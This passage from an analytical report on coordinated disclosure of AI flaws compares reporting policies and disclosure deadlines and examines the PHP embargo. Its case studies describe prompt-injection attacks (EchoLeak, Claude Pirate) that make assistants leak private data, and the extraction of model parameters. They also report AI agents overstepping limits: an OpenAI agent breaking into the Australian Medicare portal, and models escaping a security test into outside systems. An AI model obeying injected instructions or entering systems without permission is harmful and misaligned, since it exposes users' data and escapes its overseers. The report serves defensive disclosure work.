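Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 incidents involving these companies from the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports and public submissions. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents, and misinformation 15%. Only about 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The researchers also looked at 359 papers from four large security conferences and found that the papers, like the policies, concentrated on technical attacks.

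Part of this mismatch comes from how the database works, since journalists write about a chatbot that insults people but rarely hear about a leak that a company fixes quietly. A disclosure process also may not be the right remedy for offensive or false answers, because it exists to handle information that attackers don't have yet. Once a newspaper has reported a chatbot's false answers, there is nothing left to keep secret. These problems still need fixing, and Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least track them through a separate safety channel.

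Companies were also slow to address AI in their policies. Press reports of AI incidents go back to 2012, but the earliest policy in the study to mention AI was Tripadvisor's in December 2018, and it excluded AI. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, and Google and Microsoft first listed such attacks as eligible in 2023. It is unclear whether the delay was much shorter for prompt injection. Piao and colleagues say that Asana added it in 2020, but that date is doubtful because the paper gives both March and June, and the term only came into use in 2022.

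### Twelve ways to report an AI flaw

Longpre and colleagues, who propose a reporting system called FLARE-AI, compared 12 existing reporting forms. Four belong to AI companies (one each to Anthropic and Google, and two to OpenAI) and accept reports only about the company's own systems. The other eight belong to AI incident databases, coordinators such as CERT/CC and CISA, and similar bodies, and cover any developer's products.

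Only three of the 12 let the reporter stay anonymous: Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's. Nine allow public disclosure, and eight involve some sharing or coordination with other organisations. The eight include forms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the researchers found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors.

The forms range in length from seven fields on OpenAI's bug bounty form to 53 on the one for MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI. But many lack fields for details that developers need to reproduce a flaw, such as the model's version and how the reporter accessed it. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, which recipients need to know to judge how urgent the case is.

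Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers and four for coordination bodies. Security researchers tried early versions of the new form by reporting real flaws they had found. People filing reports wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. Child safety experts warned that people might commit a crime by attaching illegal images as evidence. Many AI researchers hadn't known about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, and even fewer had heard of coordinators like CERT/CC.

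### Three proposals for a shared system

Coordinated flaw disclosure, proposed by Cattell and colleagues, keeps the order of the software process: a private report, time for repair, then publication. It mainly changes what counts as a flaw and who decides. Each developer would describe its model's purpose and limits in an extended model card (a public document about the model), and researchers would compare the model's behaviour with that description. If the developer rejected a report, an independent panel would decide, whereas disputes over CVE numbers often go to the supplier first. The proposal also includes automated checks of reported flaws and a way to widen the stated scope when new problems appear.

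*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and a different group of co-authors, proposed a coordination centre for AI flaws. They were particularly concerned about transferable flaws, such as a jailbreak that works against several companies' models. A researcher would report the flaw once, and the centre would pass the report to every company that might be affected. CERT/CC already does this for software. A single case at the centre could cover a technique that works on several models with no known code in common, whereas the CVE rules generally recommend a separate number for each model.

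FLARE-AI provides the routing without setting up a new institution. The form first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities and ends. Otherwise, the first two answers determine the remaining questions. The reporter must fill in only six fields but can fill in up to 30.

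FLARE-AI produces a machine-readable report that the reporter can download or send to any of dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. If the reporter names a model, the system suggests which organisations to notify. It stores nothing by default, so the reporter keeps control of the information. Longpre and colleagues designed the reports to work with CVE records, but FLARE-AI doesn't assign public numbers. Several organisations have committed to connecting to it. The user sessions helped improve the form, but nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

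### Secrecy, definitions and supply chains

Competition between AI developers is a problem for all three proposals. A company that learns of a jailbreak has little reason to help its rivals fix the same weakness, and may not want them to know that its own model has it. FLARE-AI and the coordination centre partly avoid this problem because the reporter decides who hears about the flaw. JSOF couldn't do the same with Treck's library, because only Treck had the customer list. But the leading AI developers are publicly known, and a researcher can try a jailbreak on each of their models through an ordinary account.

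A company that receives a report doesn't have to respond, however. Most of the device vendors in Project Memoria published nothing, and AI developers could ignore a FLARE-AI report too. A coordination centre with a publication deadline would put more pressure on them. An independent panel would put the most pressure on a developer that rejects a report, but it would need test results, repair records and other evidence that the developer holds.

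The proposals handle disputed definitions differently. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, so reporters don't have to argue that a flaw qualifies before submitting it, but each recipient still decides whether the report matters. One company may treat it as a vulnerability while another files it as feedback. Cattell and colleagues' panel could settle such a case, but its decision would depend on the developer's own description of the model's purpose, and a developer could avoid many reports by writing a narrow one. That would be harder for a general-purpose assistant that the developer advertises for almost everything.

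A system that makes reporting easier will also attract more bad reports. Since July 2026, the security team for the programming language PHP has dealt with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, compared with 15 vulnerabilities that received CVE numbers. AI-assisted research has increased the number of reports. If reporters can send each report to a dozen companies at once, each company may spend time checking the same mistake. A coordination centre could check each report once before forwarding it, but it would need staff and money.

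Supply chains are the weakest part of these proposals. Longpre and colleagues do not address flaws that spread when one company adapts another's model, builds on its programming interface, or uses the same training data, which they leave to future work. FLARE-AI can suggest the right recipients only if the reporter knows which model is involved. Someone who finds a flaw in a travel company's chatbot may see only the travel company's name, just as Digi's customers saw Digi's name and not Treck's.

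Piao and colleagues suggest that companies that build on another firm's model should either forward relevant reports to its developer or say which AI services they use and where to report flaws in them. Either would help, though some companies may regard their choice of model as confidential. These steps wouldn't get warnings from the model's developer to the companies that build on it. A coordination centre could pass on those warnings, but it would need the developer to provide a list of its customers or agree to contact them.

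Extending an existing coordinator might be easier than creating a new one. In 2024 CERT/CC published lessons from its AI cases. Longpre and colleagues cite these lessons as evidence that coordinators have begun to handle AI vulnerabilities as part of their normal work, but they also find that people reporting AI flaws still rarely use coordinators. CERT/CC already accepts reports about any company's systems, allows anonymity and has a default publication date. Its form covers only vulnerabilities, so a flaw that nobody could exploit, such as biased answers, would still have to be reported elsewhere.

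### The deadlines AI companies set for others

Anthropic and OpenAI use their models to search other firms' software for vulnerabilities, and both have policies for reporting what they find. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announces shorter deadlines for vulnerabilities that the company reports from 1 January 2027. Suppliers will have 30 days for high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities and 45 days for others, instead of 90 days for all. If a supplier doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is available, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing full technical details. Its seven-day deadline for vulnerabilities that attackers are already using stays the same.

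The old deadline was based on the assumptions that people wrote fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same vulnerability in the meantime. Anthropic argues that AI has undermined both, because models can help write fixes and a vulnerability that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found with another. The company says it is seeing this happen more often, but it gave no figures in its announcement.

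A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the rate matters. Suppose that someone else has a probability *p* of finding the vulnerability in any 30-day period. The probability that this happens within 90 days is

1 − (1 − *p*)³

If *p* is 2%, the risk is about 6% over 90 days, and cutting the deadline to 30 days reduces it by only four percentage points. If *p* is 20%, the risk over 90 days is about 49%, and the shorter deadline reduces it by 29 points. But this benefit depends on the supplier having a fix ready by day 30. If there is no fix by then, any attacker can learn from the publication about a vulnerability that, at *p* = 20%, probably nobody else had found.

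Anthropic will agree to a different schedule for vulnerabilities that can't be fixed quickly, including those in critical infrastructure and those that require changes to a technical standard. Most controller makers would need that exception, since half the industrial cases that ICS-CERT closed in fiscal 2016 took more than 94 days. CERT/CC, which uses a 45-day deadline, has argued that an even shorter one wouldn't help. Anthropic sets a 30-day limit for the most serious vulnerabilities, betting that AI has made shorter deadlines useful.

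The company hasn't always enforced its current limit either. Some serious vulnerabilities it reported more than 90 days ago are still unpublished, and it is giving the maintainers another 30 days. So suppliers may find the new deadlines more flexible than they look.

OpenAI started from a similar expectation but reached the opposite conclusion. Its *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) predicted that OpenAI's models would find more vulnerabilities, and more complicated ones, and that suppliers might need more time to fix them. OpenAI therefore left its disclosure timelines open-ended by default. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), reports are private at first, and OpenAI usually publishes only with the supplier's consent. It can publish without consent if attackers are using the vulnerability, if the supplier can't be reached or hasn't acted with appropriate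 diligence, or if publication is essential to protect people. It may also inform CISA or another coordinator.

The disagreement is over which problem AI makes worse. If the main problem is maintainers' workload, they need more time, but if it is rediscovery of the same vulnerabilities by others, extra time mostly helps attackers. Anthropic wrote its policy more than a year after OpenAI, when models were much better at finding vulnerabilities, so it had more evidence about rediscovery. OpenAI's approach is more lenient toward small suppliers, but a supplier can't tell in advance when OpenAI will decide it has waited long enough.

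### The terms for their own products

OpenAI also has no fixed deadline for repairs to its own products. Under its CVE policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within three business days and asks the reporter to keep the details private while it works on a fix. The two sides agree on when to publish only after that. OpenAI's outbound rule lets it publish when a supplier fails to act with appropriate diligence, but the CVE policy has no equivalent for people who report flaws to OpenAI. A researcher whose report OpenAI didn't act on could still turn to CERT/CC, but would be going against OpenAI's request to keep the details private.

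OpenAI's request for secrecy could also hinder a shared system. If a researcher finds that the same weakness exposes users' data at OpenAI and two competitors, warning the competitors means sharing the details before OpenAI has finished handling the report. In return, OpenAI promises to keep the report within the company and "relevant partners". This part of the policy doesn't cover jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles separately, so researchers face fewer restrictions on the flaws most likely to transfer between models, but OpenAI also makes fewer commitments about them.

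OpenAI's page for reporting security incidents is more one-sided. People who use it must share information "unconditionally", so they apparently can't make a report conditional on a publication date. However, Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that exceptional critical findings can now earn that amount.

Anthropic is more open to reports about its model's behaviour. Piao and colleagues list it among the companies that actively seek reports on model safety, and it has expanded its bug bounty to cover universal jailbreaks, which work across many subjects. Longpre and colleagues found that Anthropic's reporting form allows anonymous reports and public disclosure. These surveys describe which reports Anthropic accepts but don't cover how quickly it has to fix the problems reported. A promise to publish within 30 or 45 days would match what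 the company will soon ask of others. A learned weakness that needs retraining might reasonably qualify for extra time, as a vulnerability in a power plant does.

### The PHP emergency as a test of embargoes

In October 2026, two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, which runs most of the world's websites, tested how well an embargo holds when AI does much of the searching for flaws. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, in the worse of the two, PHP could keep half-prepared data and later treat it as valid if a request reached the memory limit at the wrong moment. On a common type of server with default settings, an attacker could use this to run code without logging in.

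A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of this problem in 2024 while fixing another that an outside audit had found. The security team couldn't agree on a repair. Each option risked breaking other software or creating new problems, and nobody had shown that an attack was possible. Work stalled and restarted over many months. The Foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

On 11 August 2026 the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault. The security company Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August. These reports fit Anthropic's argument about rediscovery, but the finders weren't fully independent. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Calif found the vulnerability with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, as part of a programme that OpenAI runs, so two teams with access to the same company's models were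 looking at the same code at the same time. Wiz's discovery less than two weeks later is better evidence of rediscovery.

The embargo lasted about ten weeks, until several disclosures broke it two days before the planned release on 22 October. Calif accidentally published a video of its attack, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) adds that an anonymous post appeared on the forum Hacker News, and that the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed the vulnerabilities and their CVE numbers. PHP moved its release a day earlier.

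Before that release was ready, Chainguard, a software company that had received the fix under embargo, shipped it to its own customers. Attackers could then compare the repaired program with the old one to see what had changed, while most PHP users still had no fix to install. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, argued that reports of attacks justified the early release. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) disputes those reports and calls the decision wrong.

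Some evidence supports Lorenc. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, three days before the public leak. Either someone had leaked the details earlier, or an attacker had found the vulnerability independently. The attempts may not have worked, though, and the PHP Foundation found no working exploits among those circulating online on the evening of 20 October.

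The leak also gave website owners bad information. Daubois writes that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details. While owners waited for the patch, people shared a settings change that didn't help and didn't mention one that would have helped in the meantime. Owners took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. Even after the patch was released, many couldn't install a fix because PHP no longer supports its older versions. Greig cites a Cisco Talos estimate that about half of the vulnerable systems may never receive a patch.

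Under Anthropic's new rules, a report made on 11 August would have been due for publication by 10 September, about six weeks before PHP had a release ready. A 90-day deadline would have run until 9 November. Anthropic might well have allowed an extension, since the fix affected so much other software. But the case suggests that 30 days can be too short even when a team makes the fix its top priority and AI companies are helping. The earlier delay supports deadlines in general, because the team had let the problem linger since 2024 without one.

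OpenAI drew a five-stage plan from the episode for handling vulnerabilities that affect many products at once. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the vulnerability and test a fix, partly by having AI models look for ways around it. They then give early access to selected companies that can protect others, such as hosting providers, and bring in governments. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, more distributors and operators hear about it, and after the release everyone helps them install it. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that OpenAI led the coalition that responded to the PHP vulnerabilities, while PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release.

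The plan's criteria for early warning are an organisation's role in protecting others, how long it needs to act, and whether it can handle sensitive information. The maintainers make the final decision. This resembles the staged warnings that would have helped with Treck's library, though Chainguard's early release shows how much depends on recipients' ability to handle sensitive information. OpenAI still wants advice on how long embargoes should last and how to balance early warnings against the risk of leaks.

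Some people doubt that embargoes can last much longer in their present form. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn small public clues into working attacks, so projects need to release fixes faster. Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox replies in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* (2026) that speed can't replace a process based on trust between people. The PHP case partly supports both views, because the process held long enough to produce a fix but had very little protection once one participant made a mistake and another decided not to wait.

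Companies are also forming groups to handle the growing number of vulnerabilities found by AI. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes Athena, a coalition of about two dozen companies that removes duplicate reports and sends the rest to maintainers in batches. It had processed more than 20,000 findings by June. Athena also plans to rebuild affected software in a hardened form before the vulnerabilities become public. Chainguard, which leads the coalition, got into trouble in October for shipping repaired software before everyone else had the fix.

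For closed AI models, the lesson depends on where the flaw is. An AI company can repair a bug in its own service without telling hosting providers or distributors, so fewer people could leak it. If the bug is in an open-source library that many AI services use, the case looks like PHP's, and each AI company is one of the operators waiting for a fix. If a jailbreak works on several developers' models, competitors would have to keep it secret together. That would be hard because anyone with an account can try the same phrasing, and when the jailbreak gets out, the companies may not have a complete fix.

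## Case reports of flaws in closed AI products and the third-party software they use

Public accounts of flaws in closed AI services tend to leave out which customers a flaw exposed and whether the repair holds, which usually only the company knows. Outsiders can examine a faulty open-source library, and researchers sometimes publish how an attack worked. In several cases from 2023 to 2026, a warning would still have helped other people after the company had repaired its own service.

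### Faults in open-source components

In March 2023, ChatGPT showed some users other people's data because of a bug in a library that OpenAI hadn't written. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that the service kept user information in Redis, a fast temporary store, to avoid querying its main database for every request. Its servers reached Redis through the open-source library redis-py, which reused a shared pool of connections. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the connection, and the next request on that connection could receive it.

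Usually this mismatch caused an error. But if the leftover data happened to be of the expected type, the server accepted it and showed one user's information to another. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that accidentally caused a spike in cancelled requests, which made such leaks much more likely.

Some users saw the titles of other people's conversations. For nine hours, subscribers could also have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address and partial card details. OpenAI said the bug might have exposed payment information for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active in that period. The company took the service offline, identified the affected users from its records and notified them. It also sent the library's maintainers a patch.

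The library's repair took place in public, and selfboot.cn (2023), a programmer's blog, describes many discussions and attempted fixes. In the comments on flyingpenguin's *Privacy Violations Shutdown OpenAI ChatGPT and Beg Investigation*, one user wrote that he could still reproduce the problem in version 4.5.3 and had asked the maintainers to reopen the case. The flaw has two CVE identifiers, CVE-2023-28858 and CVE-2023-28859, the second because the first fix was incomplete.

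An outsider could therefore find a mistake in the fix without any access to ChatGPT. OpenAI's service may have been safe by then, since the company had added a check that the data belonged to the user requesting it. Other companies using the library may not have had such a check. But nobody outside OpenAI could verify the 1.2%, and another commenter complained that a percentage hides how many people it represents.

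LiteLLM is a gateway that lets developers reach hundreds of language models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two poisoned versions of it to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install Python packages. The security company Trend Micro (2026) warned that these versions stole cloud credentials and other secret keys. People noticed the attack quickly only because a bug in the malicious code crashed their machines.

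LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM used to scan its software for security problems. It says the poisoned versions were online for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) says PyPI quarantined them at 13:38, almost three hours after the upload. A company that installed the latest version at noon would be safe by LiteLLM's account, but by NHS Digital's account it should replace all its keys.

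An embargo would have made no sense here because the attackers already knew about the compromise. Coopersmith's *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (2026) passed on the warning the same day on an open security mailing list. OSV's public record of the incident, *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), is numbered under a scheme for Python packages. LiteLLM (2026) later said it had checked its last 20 versions and found no sign of tampering, and that an outside firm, Veria Labs, had reviewed the check.

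Outsiders could examine the poisoned packages line by line, but they couldn't tell which AI services had installed them unless the providers disclosed it. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made installation) weren't affected, because the image specified exact versions of its components and didn't fetch the poisoned packages.

Flaws in model-serving software can also spread when developers copy code. The security firm Oligo described an example in *ShadowMQ* (2025). Meta's Llama Stack, a toolkit for running AI models, accepted messages over a network in a format that can carry executable code. Meta fixed this flaw (CVE-2024-50050) in October 2024. Meta gave it a severity score of 6.3, while the security company Snyk gave it 9.3.

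Oligo then found the same unsafe pattern in other projects, including the widely used model server vLLM (CVE-2025-30165) and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM (CVE-2025-23254). Some files had comments naming the project the code came from. Because each project's flaw has its own CVE number, an engineer who looked up Meta's wouldn't find the others. Kasago's users had a similar problem with Treck's networking library, but anyone could search the AI projects' source code for the copied lines.

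Tools that connect models to other systems may have many more such flaws. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that the firm Alt Security found dozens in software built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Suppliers had fixed the five flaws that Alt Security made public, but many of those it reported privately were still unfixed. The headline is a little misleading because the flaws were in software built around the standard, some of it by Amazon Web Services, and the researchers didn't report breaking into Anthropic's systems.

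### Faults in AI assistants

EchoLeak is the clearest case of a flaw in a closed AI product that went through the ordinary disclosure process. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's emails and documents. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an attacker could email an employee hidden instructions, and Copilot could later leak private data without the employee clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study, explains that the attack had to get past several safeguards in turn, including a filter meant to catch hostile instructions.

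Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finalised the patch in May, and the researchers published on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). At least 131 days passed between report and publication, compared with ICS-CERT's median of 94 days for industrial cases in fiscal 2016, which included the time customers needed to install the fix. Microsoft took three to five months for the repair alone, though one case can't establish that AI flaws take longer.

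Microsoft assigned CVE-2025-32711 to the flaw, although customers had nothing to install. The company had announced in 2024 that it would assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services even when customers didn't need to install a fix. *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry by Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 and classifies it as command injection, a category that long predates language models. The existing system could therefore describe the problem reasonably well.

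The record is much less useful for finding out who was exposed. The copy at GCVE (2025) lists the affected version only as a hyphen, although the CVE rules allowed Microsoft to give the dates between which Copilot was vulnerable. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited the flaw and users didn't need to do anything. Customers could search their own mail for suspicious messages, but they had to rely on Microsoft for the finding that nobody had exploited the flaw.

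By contrast, Anthropic at first rejected a similar report the same year. *Claude Pirate* (Rehberger, 2025) showed that hidden instructions in a document could get Claude to send a user's private data to an attacker's account. Rehberger reported this on 25 October 2025, and Anthropic closed the report within about an hour as a model safety problem outside the scope of its bug bounty programme. Five days later, Anthropic told him that the report was in scope and should not have been closed.

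Anthropic's documentation had already warned that this feature could leak data, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if necessary. Operators look for this kind of workaround in an advisory, but it's hard to follow if the user has left the assistant to work alone. Anthropic corrected its first answer after Rehberger had published his findings. If someone had accepted that first answer, the ticket would have stayed closed with no fix planned.

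OpenAI patched a comparable flaw in ChatGPT that let attackers leak data by combining hostile instructions with requests to the internet's address system. The OECD's *Major Security Vulnerabilities in AI Systems ChatGPT and OpenClaw* (2026), an AI-generated summary, lists the flaw alongside critical ones in OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run themselves. OpenAI's patch protected all ChatGPT users at once, while the OpenClaw flaws exposed more than 170,000 installations.

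### Recovering part of a closed model

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, found a weakness in the way developers let customers query their models. A language model works with an internal list of *h* numbers. In its last step, it multiplies this list by a matrix *W* to get a score for each possible next token (a word or part of a word):

scores = *W* × internal list

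If there are *V* possible tokens, *W* has *V* rows and *h* columns, and *V* is usually much larger than *h*. Each set of scores may therefore contain tens of thousands of numbers, but the scores can vary in at most *h* independent directions. Someone who collects enough sets of scores can count these directions to find *h*, the model's width. With more algebra, they can also recover *W*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

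For less than $20 in queries, the researchers recovered the whole final matrix of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and showed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, then a leading commercial model, and estimated that recovering its matrix would cost less than $2,000. The matrix is only one layer, which is not enough to run a copy of the model.

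The disclosure was much like one for a controller component that several manufacturers use. Carlini and colleagues told every vulnerable service they knew of, and several others where a variation of the attack might work. They obtained OpenAI's approval before extracting its models' parameters and deleted the data afterward. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder, and the paper came out in March 2024. It gives no CVE identifier for the weakness.

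OpenAI confirmed the recovered values but asked the researchers not to publish the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, and they agreed. Other people could test the method on models with public weights, but once the companies had changed their interfaces, no outsider could repeat the attack in its original form. A warning would also have been useful to the companies' customers, because some had built products on the features that the companies restricted.

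### Anthropic and Cathedral

In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents got in through third-party sales, HR and IT software, not through Claude. Cathedral said the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's models.

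Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of systems, but said the agents hadn't reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) adds Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software. Both accounts can be true if the 12 hours cover only the successful route.

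The companies also disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. Cathedral worked under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme and says it kept its data access to a minimum. Anthropic says Cathedral didn't disclose all its testing and exaggerated the national security implications. It also accuses Cathedral of breaking its bug bounty rules, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). In their July 2026 guide, CISA and its partners ask researchers to stop once they have confirmed a flaw. Reading one employee's salary record might be necessary to prove that a system is exposed, but collecting many such records would be harder to justify.

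Outsiders can't settle this, because they have neither the activity logs nor a final report from Cathedral. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, because Cathedral sells security work and was only months old, and Anthropic was about to go public.

Neither side has named the software suppliers or the flaws, which is the more important information for other companies. The secrecy may be justified if some of the flaws are still unfixed. But Anthropic was in the water company's position, operating somebody else's faulty product, and its quick response did not help the suppliers' other customers, of whom there are presumably many.

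### OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The account is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in the Australian parliament. An OpenAI research team had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to investigate medical spending. The agent broke into the portal early on 19 June 2026, after failing to get non-public data from one government institute.

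By 12 August, 54 days later, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI first told someone in Australia another 29 days later, on 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public. It reported that a model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, read some internal files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records or personal information, and offered to provide supporting evidence.

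Services Australia found the email the following afternoon, during its daily check of the inbox. Its staff confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator didn't hear of it until nine days after the email. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September and criticised OpenAI for its delay and for using a general mailbox.

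The mailbox was a sensible place to report a vulnerability. But OpenAI also had to report an incident, because months earlier its agent had entered a government system without permission and left files on the agency's server. OpenAI should have contacted the national cyber centre as well, and much sooner. OpenAI took 54 days to recognise the problem. That delay is easier to understand given the number of runs OpenAI was reviewing, but it also shows how poorly the company was monitoring its agents at the time.

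Australia could investigate this case better than most AI customers could, because the damage was on its own server. Services Australia's staff reproduced the vulnerability and could look for traces of the intrusion. They still needed OpenAI to tell them what the agent was trying to do and whether it had kept any data.

On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary scheme for tracking, investigating and disclosing its models' misbehaviour, along with six reports. In October it disclosed four more incidents, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI rated two of them as critical, but discovered and disclosed them only months after they happened.

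First reports can also be incomplete. According to ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape*, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and entered systems at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and OpenAI later found that they had affected more outside organisations than it had first reported. A useful notice about an AI incident therefore needs updates, like the advisories on Treck's library that CISA was still revising four years later.

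### How the cases compare

| Case | Layer at fault | Who found it | Report, fix and publication | Public identifier | Who heard about it | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and redis-py | Open-source library, made worse by a server change | OpenAI, after data leaked | All in March 2023; the library needed a second fix | Two CVEs | Affected subscribers, the maintainers and the public | The bug and the incomplete fix, but not the number of people exposed |
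| LiteLLM | Open-source package | Users whose machines crashed | Attack, removal and warning all on 24 March 2026 | PYSEC-2026-2 | Everyone at once | The malicious code, but not which AI services had installed it |
| Llama Stack, vLLM and others | Model-serving software | Oligo, among others | Meta's fix in October 2024; account of the wider pattern in November 2025 | A separate CVE for most projects | Each project, then the public | The code and fixes, but not which closed services used them |
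| EchoLeak | AI assistant and its safeguards | Aim Labs | January, May and 11 June 2025 | CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft, then the public | How the attack had worked, but not whether anyone had used it |
| Claude data leak | AI assistant and its network access | Rehberger | Reported 25 October 2025; accepted 30 October; fix date unclear | None known | Anthropic, then the public | The attack, while it worked |
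| Partial model theft | Model's query interface | Carlini and colleagues | Companies changed their interfaces; paper in March 2024 | None known | Several AI developers, then the public | The method on open models; OpenAI confirmed the results on its own |
| Cathedral and Anthropic | Third-party business software | Cathedral's AI agents | Public on 26 October 2026; status of suppliers' fixes unknown | None known | Anthropic and the public; unclear for the suppliers' other customers | Almost nothing beyond the parts both companies accept |
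| Medicare portal | Government web service, entered by an OpenAI agent | OpenAI, in a later review | Breach 19 June; email 10 September; public 24 September 2026 | None known | Services Australia, then the rest of government | The flaw on the server, but not everything the agent had done |

CVE identifiers are most common where the flaw is in software that other people can install. EchoLeak is the exception, and it has an identifier because Microsoft chose to assign one to a flaw in its own service. The table can't show how typical these cases are, because it leaves out flaws that companies fixed without disclosing them.

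### Who still needs an advisory after the repair

An advisory for an industrial controller mainly tells operators which fix to install. Users of a hosted service often have nothing to install, and companies tend to conclude that the rest of the advisory is unnecessary too. Microsoft said Copilot users needed to take no action, which was true of the repair but didn't help a customer determine whether an attacker had read its documents in the months before.

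Customers who used the service while it was vulnerable need to know when the flaw existed, what data it could expose, and how the company determined whether anyone had exploited it. The last point matters because "no evidence of exploitation" might mean that the company searched complete logs or that it had no logs to search. OpenAI's account of the ChatGPT leak was fairly good by this standard. The company gave a time window, listed the exposed data, and admitted that earlier leaks were possible, although it hadn't confirmed any.

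OpenAI can notify its own subscribers privately, so public advisories matter more for people it can't reach. When a company builds a travel assistant on a closed model, the model's developer doesn't know who the travel company's customers are. If the model leaked data, the travel company would have to work out which customers to warn. To do that, it would need to know the affected model version, the access route, and the dates in a form it could compare with its own records.

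The travel company may also need to know about changes that don't affect past data. A new safety filter could block legitimate requests, and restrictions like those that followed the work of Carlini and colleagues could remove a feature. Controller makers face this problem when a component's update breaks compatibility, but they can delay installing the update while they test it. A company using a hosted model may find out about the change when its product stops working.

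Other developers need an advisory most, because their products may still be vulnerable. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as a variation on attacks already seen in a dozen products. These attacks all exploited products that had access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send information out. Microsoft's patch didn't protect other companies' assistants with the same combination, and a CVE record that names only Microsoft 365 Copilot wouldn't alert their developers.

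Other companies can learn from the finder's published account, if there is one. But the account may give attackers enough detail to copy the attack, and each company has to recognise that the flaw affects its own product. Carlini and colleagues avoided both problems by contacting the other services before publication, which they could do because few companies sold access to large models. If a flaw might affect dozens of assistants and thousands of products built on them, a researcher would need a coordinator to contact the companies.

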